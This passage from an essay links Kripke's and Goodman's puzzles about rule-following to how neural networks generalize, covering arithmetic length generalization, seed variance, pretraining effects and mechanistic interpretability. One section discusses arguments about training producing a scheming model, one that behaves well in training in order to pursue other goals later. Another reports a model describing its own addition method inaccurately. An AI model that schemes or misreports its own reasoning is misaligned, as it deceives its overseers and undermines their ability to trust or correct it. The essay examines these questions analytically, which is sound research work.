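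They also trained Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on functions of 15 inputs. In one experiment, the target was x₁·x₂ and the training data left out every case in which x₁ and x₂ were both −1. The lowest-degree function that fits the training data is x₁ + x₂ − 1, and averaged over ten runs, the Transformers learned a function very close to it. In the missing cases, x₁ + x₂ − 1 equals −3, while the target is 1.

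These Transformers read the whole input at once, whereas language models process text from left to right. When Abbe and colleagues imposed the left-to-right restriction, or used targets that depend on many inputs, the bias sometimes persisted and sometimes faded. It was also weaker in some other networks. We therefore can't assume that a large language model will learn the lowest-degree fit, but the result still shows that a strong bias toward simplicity doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the intended rule.

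The bias may also explain why networks have trouble with longer problems. Suppose a network must multiply inputs that are each 1 or −1, and no training example contains more than a few −1s. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the number of −1s acts as the length of the problem. With three inputs and at most one −1, the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 fits all the training data without any multiplication. If two inputs are −1, it returns −3 instead of 1. For 15 inputs and at most six −1s, Abbe and colleagues' theorem implies that the lowest-degree fit has an average squared error of more than 9 million, although the correct answer is always 1 or −1.

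*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that if some inputs never vary in training, the lowest-degree fit ignores them, so it must be wrong somewhere if the target depends on them. For example, when a model is trained to add numbers with up to 20 digits, the 21st digit is always missing, and a learner that ignored it would fit the data perfectly.

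### Sums with more digits

Barman and colleagues tested length generalization, which means correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. They took language models already trained on text and fine-tuned them on 50,000 sums. They then tested each model on sums within the trained range, sums with one or two more digits, and sums with three or four more. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

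| Model | Method | Most digits in training | Within range | 1–2 digits beyond | 3–4 digits beyond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | plain text | 15 | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Lucie-7B | plain text | 30 | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | plain text | 20 | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | added number features | 20 | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | aligned positions | 20 | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

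The last two rows show attempts to give Qwen3-0.6B a better bias. Number features give the model extra information about each number's size and digits. With aligned positions, digits in the same column of a sum share a position code, which marks them as belonging together. The codes contain nothing about carrying or how to add a column.

At one or two digits beyond the range, the two methods look equally good. At three or four digits beyond, aligned positions do more than three times as well, even though the other method was better within the range. Someone who stopped testing at 22 digits would have had no reason to expect this.

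According to Barman and colleagues, the problem of plus and quus predicts the collapse in accuracy on longer sums. But changing the position codes raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on 21- and 22-digit sums from 0% to 73%, with the same range of training sums. The finite list of examples allowed both results, and the difference came from the model's inductive bias. Barman and colleagues themselves say that this bias mostly determines the result.

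A score of 0% shows that a model is not adding on those inputs, but it does not show what function the model computes instead. Unlike quus, that function may have no short description. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, offer one explanation of such failures. A Transformer's attention layers take weighted averages of information from different positions, and an average of many varied numbers usually varies less than an average of a few. So as the input gets longer, the outputs of these layers vary less, and later layers receive values unlike those in training. Li and colleagues found this drop in variance in Llama-3.2-1B. Rescaling the outputs improved models' performance on longer inputs in two simple lookup tasks, but did not remove the problem entirely.

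Larger models also lose accuracy on longer sums. Using Barman and colleagues' written procedure for column-by-column addition, Qwen3-32B fell from 90% accuracy on five-digit sums to 39% on 35-digit sums, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 82% to 0%. These models are much weaker than the leading systems of 2026, so their results are weak evidence of the lengths at which those systems would fail.

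Tools change the task because a model that can run Python only has to copy the two numbers correctly and write `a+b`, which is the same expression at any length. Python then does the carrying. Barman and colleagues accept that tools may let models handle longer sums, and say this fits their argument because a tool adds something that finite examples of use do not contain. Their point is fair, but it leaves no reason to expect a system with such a tool to fail on long sums. The model with Python is like the combined system that adds column by column with the help of a short program.

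### Same data, different results

Even when the data and the network's design are fixed, training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. If an inductive bias selected one function, changing the seed would not change the model's outputs on new inputs.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model widely used at the time, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor," where the first sentence does not imply the second, they scored between 0% and 66.2%.

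According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the more successful copies used the grammar of the sentences, while the failing ones roughly compared which words appeared, regardless of order. Most of the training examples evidently fit both strategies well enough. Follow-up work reportedly found that the two groups lie in separate regions of low error, so they are not just earlier and later stages of the same learning process.

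Length generalization also varies between runs. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) compares ten models that differed only in their seeds. Some added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, while others did much worse. To separate the sources of randomness, the paper also combines three sets of starting weights with five orders of the training data. Both the weights and the order seemed to affect performance.

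*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained models to classify strings of parentheses, using data that fit two rules. One rule requires the parentheses to be properly nested, as in "(())", and the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The rules disagree only about strings like "())(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested, and the training data included no such strings. When tested on these strings, some models followed the first rule and others the second.

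In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) also looked at how the models reached their answers. They trained small Transformers with two attention layers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. Every model sorted essentially all random lists of that length correctly. They then switched off the second attention layer, and nearly all the models either still sorted perfectly or got almost every list wrong. Every model had seen the training data in the same order, so the starting weights determined which algorithm each one learned.

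The models that used both layers also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while those that needed only one layer did not. Gatmiry and colleagues attribute much of the difference to numbers that are close together. Sixteen numbers drawn from 1 to 512 are about 30 apart on average, while 256 are about 2 apart. The one-layer models have trouble when the next number is very close to the current one, which is rare in short lists and unavoidable in long ones. In the two-layer models, the first layer handles many of the small gaps and the second handles the large ones.

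In the sorting task, the more complex algorithm extended correctly, but when the models had to find the smallest number in a list, the simpler one-layer models did better on long lists. Simplicity of this kind therefore does not reliably predict which model will extend correctly. Gatmiry and colleagues could, however, make either sorting algorithm more likely by changing the size of the starting weights in each layer.

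Different training runs sometimes agree closely. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three language models, trained with different seeds, on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. Across more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training condition, the median gap between the highest and lowest learning scores was only 0.020. The larger gaps tended to occur where the models were less accurate.

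*The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) likewise found that the difficulty of the rule matters. Its models had to learn a rule about whether groups of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. With groups of four, runs learned the rule at nearly the same point in training. With groups of six, only one of three runs of one type of model learned it, even with 65,536 examples. Seeds seem to matter most when a rule is hard to learn or when the training data contain little evidence about the cases that separate it from an easier rule. Those are also the cases in which developers would most like to rely on the bias.

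### Pretraining as a bias

When a language model starts training on sums or programming problems, it already has weights from pretraining, its earlier training on text. Those weights are part of the inductive bias in the later training because they affect how the model generalizes from the new examples.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, measured how much this can vary. They pretrained 278 small Transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data did not include the cities' coordinates, so any map a model formed had to come from the statements. The models' final errors on this task were all within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each training problem used cities only from the Americas or only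 from the rest of the world, while the test problems mixed the two.

Most of the models learned the training task well, with a median accuracy of 89% on new problems of the same kind. On the mixed problems, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. Choosing models by pretraining error would hardly have helped, since only two of the 27 with the lowest error were among the 15. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each, the results depended much more on the pretraining than on the fine-tuning seed.

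Yang and Park also changed the models to find the cause. In a separate version of the experiment, giving models the cities' true coordinates raised accuracy on the mixed problems from 17% to 90%. Giving each city another city's coordinates left it at 17%. Supplying the correct coordinates therefore improved the models' inductive bias, just as aligned positions did for sums.

The 100 copies of BERT had the same pretraining but generalized very differently, so pretraining can leave more than one extension open. In Yang and Park's experiment, the results of some middling models also depended heavily on the fine-tuning seed.

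Pretraining also explains a strange result about reinforcement learning, training in which a checker scores a model's answers. In "Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example" (2025), Yiping Wang and colleagues trained a small language model for mathematics on a single problem, and its score on 500 competition problems rose from 36% to about 74%. One checked answer rules out almost none of the functions that might be correct for the other problems, so the model must already have had most of what it needed to solve them.

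Rulin Shao and colleagues went further in "Spurious Rewards" (2025). When they rewarded a Qwen model at random, its score on the same set rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers also helped. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, and Shao and colleagues suggested that the training had reinforced the model's existing habits, such as writing out its reasoning as code. Models from other families, which had different habits, often gained little or nothing.

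Mingqi Wu and colleagues criticized these results in "Reasoning or Memorization?" (2025). They found that Qwen models could often complete the test problems after reading only the first part, which suggests that the problems were in the pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model steadily, but random and wrong ones did not. The gains from random rewards may therefore reflect memorization more than mathematical ability. On either explanation, the gains came from pretraining, and a developer could not have predicted them from the rewards alone.

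### Counting functions or weighing them

Some predictions about AI rely on counting the possible results of training. One is that training will probably produce a schemer, a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. The argument is that many goals could give a model a reason to scheme, and far fewer would make it behave well for the reasons its developers intended.

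Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope rejected this argument in "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" (2024). They pointed out that a similar argument would show that neural networks can't generalize at all. Almost all functions that fit a network's training data give wrong answers elsewhere, so by counting alone we should expect a trained network to do no better than chance on new inputs. Networks do much better than that, so Belrose and Pope concluded that the number of possible results is no evidence about which one training will produce.

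Evan Hubinger, among others, objected to counting functions. He thinks we should count the settings of a network's weights, or the programs it could implement. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complex one, so simple functions count for more. If we do this, the argument that networks can't generalize fails, but an argument about scheming might still succeed if the goals that lead to scheming are simple enough.

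Mingard and colleagues' experiment shows how much the strength of the bias matters. About 2^K functions have complexity K, and each has a probability of about 2^−K, so all the functions with complexity 100 together are about as likely as all those with complexity 20. If the bias were half as strong, so that the probability fell as 2^(−K/2), the functions with complexity 100 would together be 2^40, or about a trillion, times as likely as those with complexity 20. In the experiment's networks with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average one, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex functions.

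Belrose and Pope are right that a bare count of functions proves nothing, and that includes the skeptic's infinitely many versions of quus. But rejecting the count does not show that training will produce the intended function. In Abbe and colleagues' example, weighting the functions by degree favors x₁ over the target. To predict what a large model will do, we would have to know how its training weights the particular functions we are comparing, and we cannot learn how it weights goals from experiments on tables with 128 rows. Hubinger needs this information for his version of the argument, as do its critics.

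### What the skeptic would say about a bias

Even if researchers understood inductive biases well enough to predict, for any training set, exactly how a model would treat every new input, they would not have answered Kripke's skeptic. The prediction would describe what the model is disposed to do, or what its training is disposed to produce, and the skeptic denies that dispositions make any answer correct. Barman and colleagues say that adding a bias toward the correct rule would not give a model the ability to follow rules in general. They come closer to the skeptic's argument when they reply that a disposition gives no reason to believe that it extends "in the right way" beyond the cases that formed it.

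The study of parentheses illustrates the skeptic's point. It measured accuracy by the nesting rule, so a model that followed the equal-count rule on every test string scored 0%. Measured by the equal-count rule, the same model would have scored 100%. The model's bias, however well understood, doesn't determine which score is right.

The skeptic is right about this, but a developer who wants to know whether a model will add 30-digit numbers correctly already has a standard of correctness and wants a prediction. This is Goodman's question, and a well-tested theory of the bias would answer it even if the theory did not explain what makes 125 the right answer to 68 + 57.

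Someone could still raise Goodman's problem about the theory itself. Every experiment on lowest-degree fits used a limited number of inputs, so the results are also consistent with the hypothesis that networks learn something else with more inputs. Theorems cover the larger cases for a few simple kinds of network. For the rest, we have ordinary inductive evidence, like the chemist's evidence about crystals, and more experiments can strengthen it.

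Knowing the bias even roughly can help developers choose tests, because they can then guess which rival function a model is likely to have learned. If x₂ was 1 throughout the training data, a single test with x₂ = −1 will distinguish x₁ from x₁·x₂. Gatmiry and colleagues' one-layer models sorted random lists of 16 numbers without mistakes but could not sort a shuffled list of consecutive numbers. A tester who knew that small gaps between numbers caused trouble could therefore have exposed this failure with lists no longer than those used in training.

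## Whether the rule can be read from the weights

To learn how a model extends its training, developers can also read every weight and every number it computes on the way to an answer, which nobody can do with a person. Kripke's skeptic already grants all such facts, but inspection might still answer Goodman's question about untested inputs and show which algorithm the model uses.

### Adding on a circle

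Small networks that add modulo 113 are the most favorable case. Adding two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113 means taking their ordinary sum and subtracting 113 if the sum is 113 or more, so 68 + 57 gives 125 − 113 = 12. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs, so researchers can run a network on all of them. That leaves no untested inputs on which a rival function could differ, so the finitude problem doesn't arise.

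Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer Transformer on 30% of these pairs. It eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too, and the researchers worked out how from its weights.

The network places the numbers on a circle with 113 equally spaced positions and adds them by adding angles. It mainly uses five such circles, on which each number is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions further round than the number before it. On the first circle, 68 is at position 48, an angle of 152.9°, because 68 × 14 = 952, which is eight full turns plus 48 positions. The number 57 is at position 7, or 22.3°. Adding the two gives position 55, or 175.2°. The number 12 is also at position 55, since 12 × 14 = 168 = 113 + 55.

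The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

For 68 and 57 on the first circle, this is (−0.89 × 0.93) − (0.46 × 0.38), or about −1.00, which is the cosine of 175.2°. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 12, scores 1, but 20 is only one position away on the first circle and scores almost as much. Adding the scores from all five circles separates them.

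| Spacing of the circle | Score of 12 | Score of 20 | Score of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

If the circles count equally, no wrong answer gets more than 2.6. The real network weights the circles unequally, but the same principle applies.

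Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five circles from the output scores made the network much worse. Removing everything else from the scores reduced its loss, the measure of error that training lowers, by 70%. The network therefore uses the circles to compute its output, and they are not just a pattern that someone can find in the weights.

Inspection also revealed learning that the test scores did not show. The network first memorized its training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed, but the circles were already forming and replacing the memorized answers.

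Other kinds of network can learn a similar method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained to do sums with pictures of numbers learned to represent the numbers by repeating patterns and to combine them with trigonometric formulas.

### Two algorithms or one

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that not all of them worked by adding angles. The paper calls that method the Clock and a second method the Pizza.

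The Pizza also starts with numbers on a circle, but it uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all give 4, and their midpoints all lie on the straight line between 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line through the center, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint. This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although 1 + 7 gives 8 and 2 + 8 gives 10.

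A Pizza network can still get every sum right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network's accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it was zero for certain differences between the two numbers, as their account predicts. With three circles, the network's accuracy was 91.4%. A Clock network with three circles got every sum right, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference between the numbers.

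Which method a network learned depended on its width and on how strongly it used attention. Many networks used neither. Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later detailed analysis.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups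 share. In the table above, the first circle can hardly distinguish 12, 20 and 28, but the others can.

They seem right that the methods have this much in common. Whether two networks use the same algorithm then depends on how much detail we include, just as two programs can both use merge sort but store their lists differently. But predicting where a network will fail if it loses some of its circles requires the extra detail, because only the Pizza method has trouble with opposite numbers.

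Researchers with full access to the weights have not always agreed on how networks compute their answers. McCracken and colleagues describe a dispute about networks trained to combine permutations (reorderings of a list). One group concluded that the networks represent permutations as matrices and multiply them. A second group examined networks trained under identical conditions and concluded that they instead sort the permutations into classes.

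### How language models add

Researchers can't run a language model on every sum it can accept, and the same weights are also used for many other tasks. So they study a limited range of sums, usually short ones, and look for the parts of the model that affect the answers.

In "Arithmetic Without Algorithms" (2025), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models they studied use a "bag of heuristics" rather than one general procedure. They found neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the problem or its result. One neuron might add support for answers between 150 and 180 and another for even answers, and the right answer gets the most total support. When they switched off the neurons whose patterns matched a given problem, the model became much less accurate on it.

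Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a different account in "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" (2025). They found that models represent a number by its position on several circles and by a component that grows with the number, so that the numbers form a kind of spiral. When they replaced parts of a model's internal state with values calculated from such a spiral, the model kept much of its ability to add. They argued that the models add by a version of the Clock, though they did not trace every step.

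In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8, because August is the eighth month, and then converts 14 into February. Although it represents the months on a circle, it does not find the answer by moving six places round that circle.

They showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one problem into another. When they copied it from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. When they copied it from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. The effect was imperfect, since the first experiment also made 114 more likely and sometimes the top answer.

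The same technique helped explain some of the model's mistakes. The model often gets questions like "What month is twenty months after October?" wrong. But when Feucht and colleagues copied its internal state from such questions into an ordinary sum, it gave the right total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases. In those cases it had added correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. Anyone who claims that a model can add even when its final answer is wrong needs this kind of evidence.

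Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons in one layer that do much of the adding. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of the same kind in that layer cut it only to 86%. Most of this smaller drop came from sums of two large numbers, and the researchers suspect they missed some neurons that matter for those sums. The 28 neurons form groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. The group that repeats every 5, for example, computes the remainder when the sum is divided by 5.

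This result suggests that the first two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a sum is one more than a multiple of 5 is a simple pattern detector, and it can also be part of a circle. It is still disputed whether the neurons together amount to a general procedure. In Llama-3.1-8B they seem fairly well organized, at least for small sums, but Feucht and colleagues warn that other models may work differently.

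Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the rough size of the sum. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute the sum's last digit, 5. Together they give 95. The researchers traced these paths in a simplified replacement for the model and checked the method by altering the original model. The account still depends partly on how closely the replacement matches the original.

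When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This was a wrong account of what had happened inside the model, but a good reason for thinking that 95 is the right answer. People who do sums by shortcuts might also give the school method if asked to justify the result. Kripke's demand for justification concerns reasons of this kind, not the process that produced the answer.

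### What a probe can show

Finding information inside a model is easier than showing that the model uses it. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal state to predict something, such as the last digit of a sum. Barman and colleagues used probes on two versions of Llama-3.2-1B trained to add. One had only ordinary training on sums, while the other also received number features in its input and extra training to represent properties such as digit positions and carries.

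| What the probe predicts | Ordinary training | With added training | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the first number | 87.0% | 99.6% | 10% |
| Last digit of the second number | 98.1% | 99.8% | 10% |
| Last digit of the sum | 12.7% | 84.8% | 10% |
| Last two digits of the sum | 1.4% | 9.6% | 1% |

The added training made the last digit of the sum much easier to read from the model's internal state, but the model's accuracy still collapsed on sums a few digits longer than those in its training. Barman and colleagues conclude that better access to numerical information inside a model is not enough for it to extend addition reliably to longer sums.

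They are right to state this conclusion narrowly. A model can fail on a long sum because it represents the numbers badly or because it applies the procedure badly, and they say their probes do not fully separate the two. The probes also used only numbers from 0 to 999, while the collapse came with numbers of more than 15 digits. The last digit of the sum may have been as hard to read on those longer problems as it was before the added training.

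The model with ordinary training must have worked out the last digit somewhere, despite the probe's low score of 12.7%, because it got most sums right within its training range. The probe looked at one position and could find only information in a simple form. A probe can therefore fail even when a model has the information. It can also find information that the model doesn't use. For example, researchers can easily find the circle of months in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model does not add by moving round it.

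### Several explanations of one network

Even when researchers alter a network to test their explanation, a different explanation may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network, with two middle layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

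There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. An explanation of the network has to identify both the steps and the neurons that carry them out.

Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. They did not count interpretations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, the change that turned AND into OR in the electronic gate described earlier.

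They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could carry out their steps. To pass, an algorithm had to predict exactly how the output would change when they replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on another input. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways to match their steps to neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the number of neurons in each middle layer rose from two to five, the median number of interpreted circuits grew from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

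Some of these explanations may be compatible. Zhong and colleagues found networks that run several copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, so two circuits that both compute XOR could both be real parts of one network. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise notes that many circuits can implement a given algorithm. Hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit are more troubling, because they attribute different steps to the same neurons.

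Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. A pragmatist could accept any explanation that predicts the network's behavior and helps people control it. Someone who wants a single explanation could prefer the smallest circuit, but they found that more than one circuit remained under this criterion, and they doubt that an explanation is wrong merely because another uses one fewer neuron. A more promising option is to require an explanation to account for everything in the network, including the parts it leaves out. They accept that the problem might not affect large language models, but they think anyone who believes this should show why.

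XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small random variations that the researchers added, so it puts few constraints on what happens inside the network. That probably explains part of the excess. An important difference from Kripke's result is that the researchers knew all the network's weights and could predict its output for any input, but could not settle which simplified description of the network to call its algorithm.

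### Proofs that use the mechanism

An explanation can be useful without being unique if it supports a proof. In "Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues studied small Transformers trained to return the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running such a model on every input proves how accurate it is, but the computation required grows quickly with longer lists.

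A shorter proof uses the fact that the model gives larger numbers more attention and then copies the number that receives the most. One can calculate from the weights how much extra attention a larger number gets in the worst case, and how far the rest of the model could disturb the result, without running every list. If the disturbance is too small to change the answer for some group of lists, the model must be right on every list in that group.

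Gross and colleagues tried 102 versions of this strategy on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require a better understanding of the model, and a more accurate understanding gave stronger guarantees. The main difficulty was that the weights also contain many small irregularities that no one can explain. A proof has to allow for all of them reducing accuracy at once, so the accuracy it guarantees can be well below the model's actual accuracy.

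In "Modular addition without black-boxes" (2024), Chun Hei Yip and colleagues applied the approach to the Pizza algorithm. They found that the neurons together estimate the area under a curve, with each neuron in effect adding the area of one thin rectangle. They used this to calculate a bound on how far the network's calculation can differ from the trigonometric formula.

A proof like this is valid even if hundreds of other explanations fit the same network, because it relies only on calculations from the weights. It also covers every input in its range, which no sample of tests can do. But the person who writes the proof must first supply a definition of the right answer, such as the largest number in the list.

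### Addition with errors

Inspecting the weights can rule out particular rival rules. For the network that adds modulo 113, it can rule out a version of quus that treats numbers from 57 up differently. On each of the network's circles, the step from 56 to 57 is the same as the step from 3 to 4, and nothing in the trigonometric method depends on a cutoff. The evidence is weaker for a language model. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B account for most but not all of its accuracy on small sums, and an exception for unusual inputs could depend on parts that nobody has explained.

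Researchers can also predict where a procedure will fail by inspecting the model. Philip Quirke and Fazl Barez studied a small Transformer trained to add multi-digit numbers. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) summarizes their finding that the model handles the digits in parallel and uses different algorithms for different positions. This explained a rare kind of error in sums such as 44,445 + 55,555, where a carry from the last column must pass through every other column. Such sums are so uncommon that random tests could easily miss them.

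To call these outputs errors, though, we have to assume that the model should be adding. The Pizza network with only one circle shows the difficulty. It gets 32.8% of sums right, so we could describe it as adding with many errors, or as computing some other function perfectly. Its score for a possible answer c to a + b is approximately

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w depends on the spacing of the circle. The second factor is largest when c is the right answer. The first shrinks toward zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle, which makes the scores too close together to separate the candidates reliably. The formula explains the right and wrong answers equally well, and nothing in it marks the wrong ones as failures.

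One might reply that the weights do contain a standard, an ideal procedure that the network follows imperfectly. Nanda and colleagues' results make this reply attractive. The trigonometric method explains 95% of the variation in their network's output scores, and removing what doesn't fit the method improves the network's performance, so it is natural to regard the rest as noise.

But "better" here means only that the network's outputs are closer to the correct sums modulo 113. Removing those parts would make the network worse at reproducing the original network's outputs. So this test already uses addition as its standard.

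A defender could drop the test and appeal to simplicity instead, which can reasonably separate a procedure from noise but not right answers from wrong ones. The trigonometric method has a short description and the remaining 5% apparently does not, and we can say this without mentioning correct sums. But some wrong answers come from the procedure itself. The one-circle Pizza's failures on opposite numbers follow from the same short formula as its successes, so by this standard they would count as correct, as would the Pentium's wrong quotients.
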